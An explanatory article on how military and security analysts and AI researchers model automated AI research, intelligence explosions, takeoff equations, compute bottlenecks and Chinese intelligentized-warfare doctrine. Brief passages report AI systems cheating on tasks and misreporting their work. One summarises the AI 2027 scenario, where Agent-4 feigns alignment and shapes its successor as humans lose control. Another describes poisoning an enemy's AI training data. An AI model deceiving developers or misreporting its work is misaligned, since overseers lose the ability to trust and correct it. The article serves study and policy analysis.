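# How military and national security thinkers model automated AI research

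## Automated AI research as a security question

Automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research and development, from ideas and code to experiments and analysis, with little or no human labor. The leading AI companies are working toward it and have already handed much of the work to their own systems. It matters mainly because it might set off an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Computer scientists have long discussed the idea, but defense ministries, military theorists and security think tanks approach it differently, through doctrine, historical comparison, game theory and nuclear deterrence theory.

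### What the work consists of

AI research runs in a cycle. Researchers think of an idea, such as a change to the learning algorithm or a new way of producing training data, then write the code and test the idea in experiments, which use up computing power. If the results hold up, the change goes into a training run, the computation that produces a new model and can take three months or more. Staff then test the model, fix what they can and put it to use.

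AI systems now help at every stage of AI research, though unevenly. At Anthropic, a leading American developer, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures collected by Chan and colleagues. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed on their own, with only high-level human supervision, was much smaller, at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. Writing code is a large part of a research team's work, but so is choosing what to try and noticing when a result is wrong. AI systems have begun to do some of this too, and in some situations they predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. But they also cheat on tasks, misreport their own work and fail at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

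So AI research is partly automated, most heavily in coding. Tentative extrapolations in the same paper suggest that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital, its success is easy to measure, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. That order is odd and important to a military reader because the acceleration could begin while AI is still poor at many of the jobs armed forces would want it for.

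### Why it concerns a defense ministry

AI companies are spending a larger share of US economic output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program did combined. The US government ran those two programs and knew roughly what it was getting, but private companies run AI development and use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them. Software advances also leave few of the traces that intelligence services are used to looking for. Better chips take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use an improved AI system for the next round of research almost at once.

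The security argument is that automating AI research could greatly widen a small lead. Suppose that two states' AI programs are six months apart. If both progress at the same speed, the gap stays at six months. Now suppose that automation makes the leader's research ten times faster while the follower still relies on people. Six months later, the gap is five years of work at the old pace, and neither the follower nor the leader's own regulators have had much time to respond. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could in this way turn a modest lead in military research or operations, for example in cyberspace, into a decisive one. They also warn that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or take preemptive action.

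The arithmetic assumes a good deal. The follower might copy or steal the leader's methods. Superhuman skill might arrive in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it becomes general. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for physical experiments and supply chains. Chan and colleagues concede all of this. But the danger of preemption exists if a nuclear-armed rival believes an explosion is about to happen, whether or not it does. This kind of problem is more familiar to people who study deterrence than to people who study machine learning.

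### Two starting points

Alignment researchers study how to make advanced AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and what happens if the systems do not. When they think about automated AI research, they start by asking which research tasks AI can do, how much faster the work goes as a result, and whether each gain makes the next one easier to get. They typically produce takeoff models, which are quantitative or step-by-step accounts of how fast AI would improve once AI does the research. These models contain little detail about states, if any, and often include only "a leading developer" and perhaps "a rival".

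Defense thinkers start from wars, rivals and institutions. They ask who would gain from automated AI research, how the other side would respond, and whether an army or a ministry could use the technology at all. They usually say little about the technology itself. They assume a rate of progress rather than explain it, then analyze what follows.

The two groups also worry about different failures. Defense planners mostly fear that an adversary will automate AI research first. Alignment researchers worry at least as much about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, whoever built it. Some people write for both audiences. Still, the 22 people who signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, including senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, list universities, companies and policy institutes as their affiliations, and none lists a defense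 ministry or a military college.

### Net assessment and the revolution in military affairs

Much of how the American defense community thinks about new technology comes from a small Pentagon office that does net assessment, a long-range comparison of rival powers' strengths, weaknesses and ways of competing, made to find where advantage lies. The assessment is "net" because a planner learns little from counting his own missiles until he compares them with what the opponent has, fears and is likely to do. The Department of Defense (2026), in its historical list of key officials, says the director of net assessment compares the standing, trends and future prospects of US military capabilities with those of other countries to spot threats and opportunities early. The post dates from 1973, and its first holder, Andrew Marshall, stayed until January 2015.

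The office became best known for an idea that came from Soviet theorists, who worked out what new American systems meant for warfare before the Americans did. In the 1980s these theorists wrote of a "military-technical revolution" driven by American reconnaissance-strike systems, which joined sensors that could find a target to precision weapons that could hit it. Soviet plans for a war against NATO relied on superior numbers and successive waves of attack, and an enemy able to find and destroy the later waves before they reached the front would ruin those plans. A short history from CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how Marshall and his colleagues adopted this analysis and broadened it by looking for earlier changes of the same kind.

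Marshall's version became the revolution in military affairs: a new combination of ways of fighting and ways of organizing, often driven by technology, that makes the previous means of war obsolete. CSET breaks it into four parts:

- technological change;
- the building of that technology into military systems;
- new ways of operating with those systems;
- changes in the structure of the force.

Germany's blitzkrieg needed tanks, but it also needed commanders to plan around speed and separate the tanks from the infantry. Aircraft carriers are a better example because the US and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft. According to CSET, the American advantage came from the operating patterns and structures that the US Navy developed around them. Marshall wrote in a memorandum that "technology makes possible the revolution," but he held that the revolution happens only when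 armed forces develop new ways of fighting and, often, create new organizations to carry them out.

After precision weapons performed well against Iraq in 1991, many officials began to speak of reconnaissance-strike as *the* revolution, though Marshall's circle had meant it as one in a series. Some expected technology to eliminate the confusion of war. Two decades of counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan then drew attention away from the idea. Chinese strategists, who had watched the Gulf War closely, kept working with the idea of successive revolutions. Their current term for the stage organized around AI, "intelligentized warfare," is part of that line of thought.

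CSET's forecast that AI was unlikely to reshape military affairs in the near term relied on the brittleness of AI systems at the time, so it is a poor guide to the systems of 2026. The four-part scheme does not depend on that forecast, and it shows where the two groups are likely to disagree. Automated AI research acts directly on the technology. Even if a takeoff model has the technology advancing by a factor of ten or a hundred, someone trained in Marshall's tradition will still ask what happened to the other three parts. An alignment researcher can answer that sufficiently capable AI would help with those too, by designing the systems and working out how to fight with them. Marshall's historical cases cannot settle this disagreement, because none of them involved a technology that could do this kind of work.

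### What became of the Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had a dozen or so people and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to a 2025 commentary by the strategist Andrew Krepinevich, a former member of its staff, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). Krepinevich credits the office with anticipating China's military challenge by several decades. On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed. His memo, obtained by Breaking Defense, reassigned all the staff and canceled related contracts (*Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). The Pentagon's spokesman promised the same day to rebuild the office in line with the department's priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). A commentary from RSIS (2025), a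 school of international studies in Singapore, judged the closure at least partly political, citing a Pentagon social media post that tied the office to the "Russian collusion hoax".

The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form. However, the August 2026 edition of the Department of Defense's list still classes both the office and the directorship as "disestablished" and names no director after March 13, 2025. Most likely some version of the office exists with less standing than before, but the public record does not show what it works on. The timing was unlucky either way, because the Pentagon was dismantling and then partly rebuilding its main office for long-range comparison during the same year and a half in which AI went from writing a small share of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

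### One phrase for two things

Automated AI research is distinct from both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Automated AI research could come before either and might lead quickly to both. A state could also have AI that runs its own research and development without having AI that can plan a military campaign.

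Since September 2026, the last of these words has had a second, official meaning in the United States. On September 22, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would say "super intelligence" from then on, because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, noted that the term already referred to intelligence beyond human capabilities, and could not establish whether Trump meant it in that sense. A week later, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026), its purpose is to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The new label therefore covers everything the old one did, including simple software such as a program that schedules truck repairs.

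The change is incomplete. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*) and left existing legal definitions alone for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). In early December some federal agencies were still writing "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Spelling doesn't reliably separate the order's meaning from the researchers' either. The order uses two words and researchers mostly use one, but journalists use the single word for both. Giella's article also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubting that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", which is a warning about superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

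Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts find the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. Without other evidence, the phrase "field super intelligence" in a Pentagon document from late 2026 means only "field AI" and does not show that anyone at the Pentagon expects an intelligence explosion.

### How much of defense thinking is in the open

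The published material is mostly American and Chinese. Allied governments have published far less on automated AI research in particular, so a claim about what "militaries" think is usually about the American and Chinese militaries. Much of the material is also the work of individuals, including officers writing in professional journals, think tank analysts, and academics at military universities. Doctrine is what an armed force officially teaches and expects its people to follow. An essay by a colonel is not doctrine, even if censors or superiors approved it. It shows that an idea is circulating, but it is often impossible to tell how far up the ranks the idea has spread.

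Secrecy also limits the public evidence. Much of the Office of Net Assessment's work was highly classified, and some of its studies had only one or two readers, according to *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times story that ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. A careful American or Chinese assessment of automated AI research could exist without leaving any public trace. Alignment researchers have a similar problem with AI companies. Chan and colleagues complain that much of the data needed to judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely sits inside the firms automating the research, and that current reporting rules do not adequately cover how those firms use AI internally. A defense ministry's silence about intelligence explosions is therefore weak evidence that it has not thought about them. It is slightly better evidence that the idea has not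 reached procurement and training documents, since many of those are public.

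## How takeoff models get from automated research to sudden change

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. Each machine would then design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this conclusion doesn't follow. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the loop may run short of something that more intelligence can't supply, such as chips. Takeoff models are mostly attempts to work out when Good's loop would speed up and when it would die away.

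### The loop, step by step

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. They focus on software and hold the stock of chips fixed.

The workforce could suddenly become very large, because a company that has one good automated researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate the number from tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI systems wrote about 500,000 tokens each on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system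 would need no more computing power than today's systems do, and it leaves none for OpenAI's paying customers. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the automated workforce would equal 200,000 researchers. That is more than any AI company has ever hired; the leading ones employ thousands.

In the second step, this workforce improves the software it runs on. If it finds a way to run the same system on half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and all of them can look for the next efficiency gain. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

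Other technologies have similar loops. Better chips run better chip-design software, for example, but this has not led to explosive progress. AI may differ in how much of the work the technology does. When people still do most of a job, faster tools speed up only part of it. As AI systems take over more of the research, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

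### The condition for acceleration

Most takeoff models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces economic growth. Let A be the level of software, meaning roughly how much useful work a given amount of computing power yields, and let L be the amount of research labor. Then

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower λ means they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time software doubles in quality.

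As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire, and progress slows unless they keep hiring. Full automation changes what L is. The labor now comes from the software itself, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L in the equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and each improvement makes the next one come faster. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady rate when r equals 1, and slows when r is below 1. The ratio is also the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles once. When r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the software, which then supplies more than enough labor for the next doubling.

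The step from L to A is easy to justify for efficiency gains, since halving the cost of running a copy doubles the number of copies, but it is harder to justify for gains that make each copy smarter. Chan and colleagues assume that smarter systems add to the effective workforce in the same proportion. They call this assumption potentially questionable, and nobody knows how many average researchers are worth one brilliant one.

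### What r might be

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from two researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared the rate of improvement in AI software with the amount of research behind it for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Nobody has a good count of research effort, so they used the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models.

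The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90% credible interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, meaning that the true value has a 90% probability of being in that range if the model is right. The intervals for the two other fields start at 0.73 and 0.38, so they include values at which the loop would fade.

Chan and colleagues then work out how fast progress would accelerate if the central estimates were right. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at about 4.5 months, which is how long training efficiency has recently taken to double through software alone. The pace rises tenfold after A doubles about 8.5 times. Rounded up to nine, these doublings would take about 17 months in total, after which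 a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump from adding millions of automated researchers at once. It also uses an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than two and a half times as fast. Economists normally set λ at 1 or below, because extra researchers get in each other's way. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same r stretches the 17 months to about 23. The difference matters little to a defense ministry, which would struggle with either timeline, but a true r of 0.9 would matter a great deal because progress would then slow down.

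Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the evidence is weak. Paper counts leave out ideas that cross from one field to another, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision and are now used in language models. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Computing grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year, staff by 2.3 and software efficiency by 3. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, their central guess, and staff gets one-third, r is just under 1. This method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true figure could be higher. Chan and colleagues argue that the estimates could instead be too high. Software and computing power grew together in the years covered, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from more chips.

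The equation may also be wrong for this purpose, because Jones wrote it for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years. Taken literally, it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes.

### Diminishing returns and the supply of chips

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow or stop the loop: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed amount of time. Diminishing returns are already in the equation, as β. In chips, agriculture and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. An r above 1 means the growing workforce more than offsets diminishing returns.

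A shortage of computing power is the constraint most likely to stop the loop altogether. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips, and a few million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips could spend most of their time waiting to use them. The outcome depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce experiments by choosing and designing them better. When it is below 1, adding researchers soon produces almost no extra progress. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, but if they did, human researchers could have set one off without any automation.

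Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. When they measured computing as raw computing power, the estimate was 2.58, which would let the loop run. When they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, the estimate was about zero, which would stop the loop.

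Both results come from the same 27 observations, which are poor. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They did establish that the answer depends on whether a new idea needs a test near full scale. Small experiments have correctly predicted how some methods behave in large systems. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs and fairly small ones in little runs, so a small test would have understated its benefit.

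In a middle case, scarce chips slow the loop without stopping it. Ho and Whitfill find that under one standard formula for this case, all their estimates of r must be divided by three, which puts them all below 1.

This is the best argument against an explosion, but a feedback loop that eventually fades could still begin with a burst of rapid progress. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines a version of the economists' objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Under the formula he uses, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. Even with that bottleneck, a year of progress at the normal pace would take about twelve days, and diminishing returns would need time to slow it down.

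Data is a related limit, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having models generate attempts and learn from the ones that work. This method suits AI research well, because a program can often check whether a change helped. It is less suited to biology, where feedback comes from slow, expensive experiments, and the same is presumably true of much of war.

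### Tasks that machines cannot yet do

The equation for r assumes that AI already does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

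Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the workforce never grows. A self-sustaining explosion needs both to improve fast enough, so r now has two versions, and both must exceed 1.

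To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses measurements of the longest tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. His best estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, both exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, so the jobs AI can't yet do are probably not the main obstacle. The model doesn't cover the computing power that experiments and training need, so a shortage of chips could still stop an explosion in many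 of the simulations where both exceeded 1.

AI may also become very good at some parts of research and stay mediocre at others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". For instance, if the low-level code that runs on a chip is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its speed, and that source of progress is then exhausted. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving AI while its usefulness in the wider economy lags behind. Such an explosion would be real but might bring little military benefit.

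They calculate that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself. They measure capability on an index maintained by Epoch AI, and find that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though that figure has been rising.

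### How long each round takes

If each round of the loop needs a new training run of at least three months, the company can complete at most four rounds a year, however many researchers it has.

The standard equation leaves out this delay, because it treats progress as continuous, with each small gain feeding back at once. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts the delay back in and calls it the generation time. He shows that growth can head toward infinity at a fixed date, as the standard equation predicts when r is above 1, only if the generation time shrinks toward zero. Without that, growth could still be faster than exponential. A long generation time with large gains per round would produce a few big jumps, which may be worse for a rival or a regulator than a steady climb, because there are fewer intermediate systems to learn from.

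Companies can shorten the rounds, though, by continuing to improve a model after its main training run instead of starting again. Forethought adds in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so the loop could gradually speed up its own slowest steps. How far that can go is unknown, and Chan and colleagues could find no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold research back.

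### What AI researchers themselves expect

The inputs to these equations are so uncertain that using them requires judgment, and the judgments of people who build AI systems differ depending on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews contained doubts, on technical grounds, that growth would be explosive. Most of the disagreement was therefore about the frictions that could slow recursive improvement.

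Employees of the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers attributed the difference to having seen, from inside the companies, past objections fail, though they also mentioned that firm believers often leave universities to join the companies. More skeptical interviewees said that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. These explanations are all plausible, and more than one could be true.

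Computing power was the most frequently mentioned constraint, coming up in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Fifteen people distinguished running experiments from deciding which ones are worth running, a skill researchers call taste, and they often expected taste to be harder to automate. That expectation already looks outdated. By August 2026, preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research taste, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

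Two other findings bear on security. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep systems capable of research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. A professor from China described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and the Chinese public as skeptical of an intelligence explosion. This is one person's impression, and the whole sample is small and was not meant to be representative. The interviewers invited 182 people, and most did not take part.

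### Adding states to the loop

None of the models described so far includes a government. Alignment researchers bring governments in mainly through scenarios, which are detailed stories about how events might unfold. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which draws on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback and Daniel Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and officials that senior are unlikely to read any of the equations.

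In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates coding and then AI research, passing a series of milestones within months during 2027. Each generation of its AI is more capable and harder to supervise than the last. One of them, Agent-4, pretends to share its developers' aims and begins shaping its successor. Meanwhile, the Chinese Communist Party consolidates China's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. When they published the story, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

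*AI 2027* is specific enough to grade, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found progress on measurable quantities running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The predictions about states and security were less accurate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the same group published in August, acknowledges that China has apparently not consolidated its AI projects, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are less secure than the scenario's OpenBrain was supposed to be by then. The prediction that Chinese models would be some six months behind was about right. On this record, the group is better at forecasting technology than government behavior, though one scenario is a small sample.

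They now work as the AI Futures Project and publish regular forecasts from a quantitative model. One milestone is the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August method uses three of Kokotajlo's median estimates: AI made coding twice as fast, the gain over unaided work was doubling every five months, and an automated coder corresponded to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to spring 2028.

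In the same update they began to account for the time it takes to train models with new algorithms, and this made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower.

Forecasts jumped after METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had sped up sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had projected it would five months later. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. By this they mean, roughly, a system that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the world's best human team working without AI. They wrote the update in a hurry and warn that it may contain errors. A forecast that moved this far on one estimate about one company could also move back. Still, it has reached military readers. Nine days later, Croxton (2026)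 reported in the defense press, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

Forethought's paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after AI research is fully automated. Effective computing power for training, which combines more chips with better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that improvement would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

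Writers usually draw the military conclusion at this point, from one actor's lead in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect one actor to dominate. They expect automation to keep widening a small lead, and the leader then to use its AI to develop weapons and defenses that no rival can match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the best-known case of this kind. But the equation for r supports the claim of a widening gap in AI only if the follower can't copy the leader's work, and it doesn't support the claim about weapons, which needs a separate argument.

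### What the equations have no term for

A takeoff model tracks software, research labor and sometimes chips and data, but it has no variable for weapons. Before a better AI system can lead to a better air defense network, engineers have to design the network, factories have to build it, crews have to test it and learn to use it, and someone has to pay for it. AI could shorten many of these steps, but r measures returns in AI research, not in missile production. The closest the economic models come to a weapons variable is the broad capability in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which benefits from the loop without feeding back into it and can lag far behind.

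The models also leave out rivals, in most cases deliberately. The AI Futures Project's forecasts describe what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, which rules out government intervention to slow it. Forethought's calculations and those of Chan and colleagues hold the stock of chips constant. But a state that thought it was about to lose everything might sabotage a rival's data center or cut off its chip supplies, which would shrink that stock. It might also seize its own companies' chips and use them all for research, which would speed up the loop. Leaving rivals out therefore biases the forecasts, but nobody knows in which direction. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments run war games on an intelligence explosion, which is a sensible way to study reactions that can't be written as equations.

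The models are even less useful for understanding command. In the equation, a better system is put to work as soon as it exists, but in an armed force someone has to decide whether to trust it, which decisions to give it, and who is responsible when it gets one wrong. *AI 2027* does describe the people nominally in charge losing control, but that account is based on judgment and wargames, and no value of r would confirm or refute it.

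## Chinese military writing on intelligentized warfare and AGI

Takeoff models don't cover weapons and command, which is roughly where Chinese military writers begin. Authors in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have published a great deal on how AI will change combat and very little on how fast AI would improve once it did its own research. Most of their writing concerns intelligentized warfare (智能化战争). A few Chinese texts go further, such as a 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper and a 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, which both raise possibilities that alignment researchers would recognize.

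### Three stages of warfare

PLA theorists sort modern warfare into mechanized, informatized and intelligentized stages. Mechanized forces competed on the range, mobility and firepower of their tanks, ships and aircraft. From the 1990s, informatized forces linked these platforms through networks, and the advantage went to whichever side collected more information and kept it from the enemy. In the intelligentized stage, AI takes over judgments that people used to make with that information. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain that the order matters because a force with enough modern weapons generates more data than its staff can handle, so it needs AI to manage the data and automate the weapons.

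The idea of intelligentized warfare owes a good deal to the 2016 match in which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a report based on a wide reading of public Chinese sources, describes high-level PLA seminars on the match. Influential strategists took AlphaGo's win as proof that AI could handle the kind of analysis that war requires. In October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Party's congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, also covers intelligentization. That same year, Xi listed the three stages as steps toward a "world-class" military by mid-century.

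Xi's statements carry the most authority, and the textbook comes next because it shows what senior officers learn. Neither settles what an intelligentized force would look like. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a 2021 study by Pollpeter and Kerrigan for the American research organization CNA, found no agreed definition in 52 Chinese articles published from October 2017 to December 2020. PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, ran 69% of them, and authors at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's top institute for military science, wrote more than a quarter. The sample therefore shows what well-placed people were free to argue in print, but it is a poor guide to technology. One author, citing unnamed media reports, wrote that American forces had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make Iraqi insurgents surrender.

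By the mid-2020s, the writing had become more practical. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and official media. Most were about kill chains, the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Two writers from an air defense brigade, for example, described a system that works like a dispatch service. Commanders issue a live list of targets, and software compares the available weapons, assigns each strike and coordinates the fire. Much of the other research dealt with narrower problems, such as recognizing radar jamming or keeping drones in formation.

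This is good evidence of what PLA institutes are working on, but weak evidence of what PLA units can do. Wang and colleagues found many reports of units using AI in warehouses and supply. They found only conceptual discussion of faster combat decisions and cooperating groups of AI systems in PLA publications, although a state television program in January 2026 showed one operator controlling more than 200 drones. They also had to rely on abstracts where journals kept the full text offline.

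### Decision speed and the battlefield singularity

Much of the doctrine is about speed. The American colonel John Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster can act while its opponent is responding to a situation that has already changed. PLA writers often use Boyd's loop. They write that informatized warfare sped up the movement of information, whereas intelligentized warfare speeds up the whole loop, including the decision. Some writers in CNA's survey expected AI to cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or less.

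A side can also win this contest by slowing the enemy down. PLA writers call this cognitive warfare, by which they mean any operation that shapes what an opponent perceives and believes. Against an enemy that relies on AI, it includes falsifying training data, tampering with command software and flooding sensors with decoys. One author gave the early example of a Russian air base in Syria, whose defenders used electronic warfare to take control of 6 of the 13 drones attacking it.

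PLA writers disagree about how much decision-making to leave to people. Human-machine teaming came up in 34 of CNA's 52 articles, and most authors wanted people to stay in command, at least at the strategic level. Some cited Marxist and Maoist teaching that people determine the outcome of wars. Others argued that war is partly an art, or that finding the weak points in an enemy's AI takes human ingenuity. A minority expected machines to take over as combat became too fast and complicated for anyone to follow.

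In 2017, Kania found the most extreme version of that view among certain PLA thinkers, who expected a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), a point at which the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat. They reasoned that if one side uses AI to shorten its decision loop, the other has to do the same or lose. Each decision that one side hands to a machine puts pressure on the other to hand over another, until an officer who must approve every shot becomes a handicap. People then move from being "in the loop", where they approve each action, to being "on the loop", where machines do most of the fighting while people plan, command, supervise and keep ultimate authority.

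The battlefield singularity concerns the tempo of combat, not of AI research, so the name is misleading for anyone who knows the word "singularity" from discussions of an intelligence explosion. Kania limited her report to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. A navy could reach a battlefield singularity with missile-defense software that never improves itself, and some air and missile defenses were already highly automated when she wrote. Conversely, a company could automate all its research while its country's army still required an officer to approve every strike. Believing in the battlefield singularity therefore doesn't commit anyone to a view about r, the returns to research effort.

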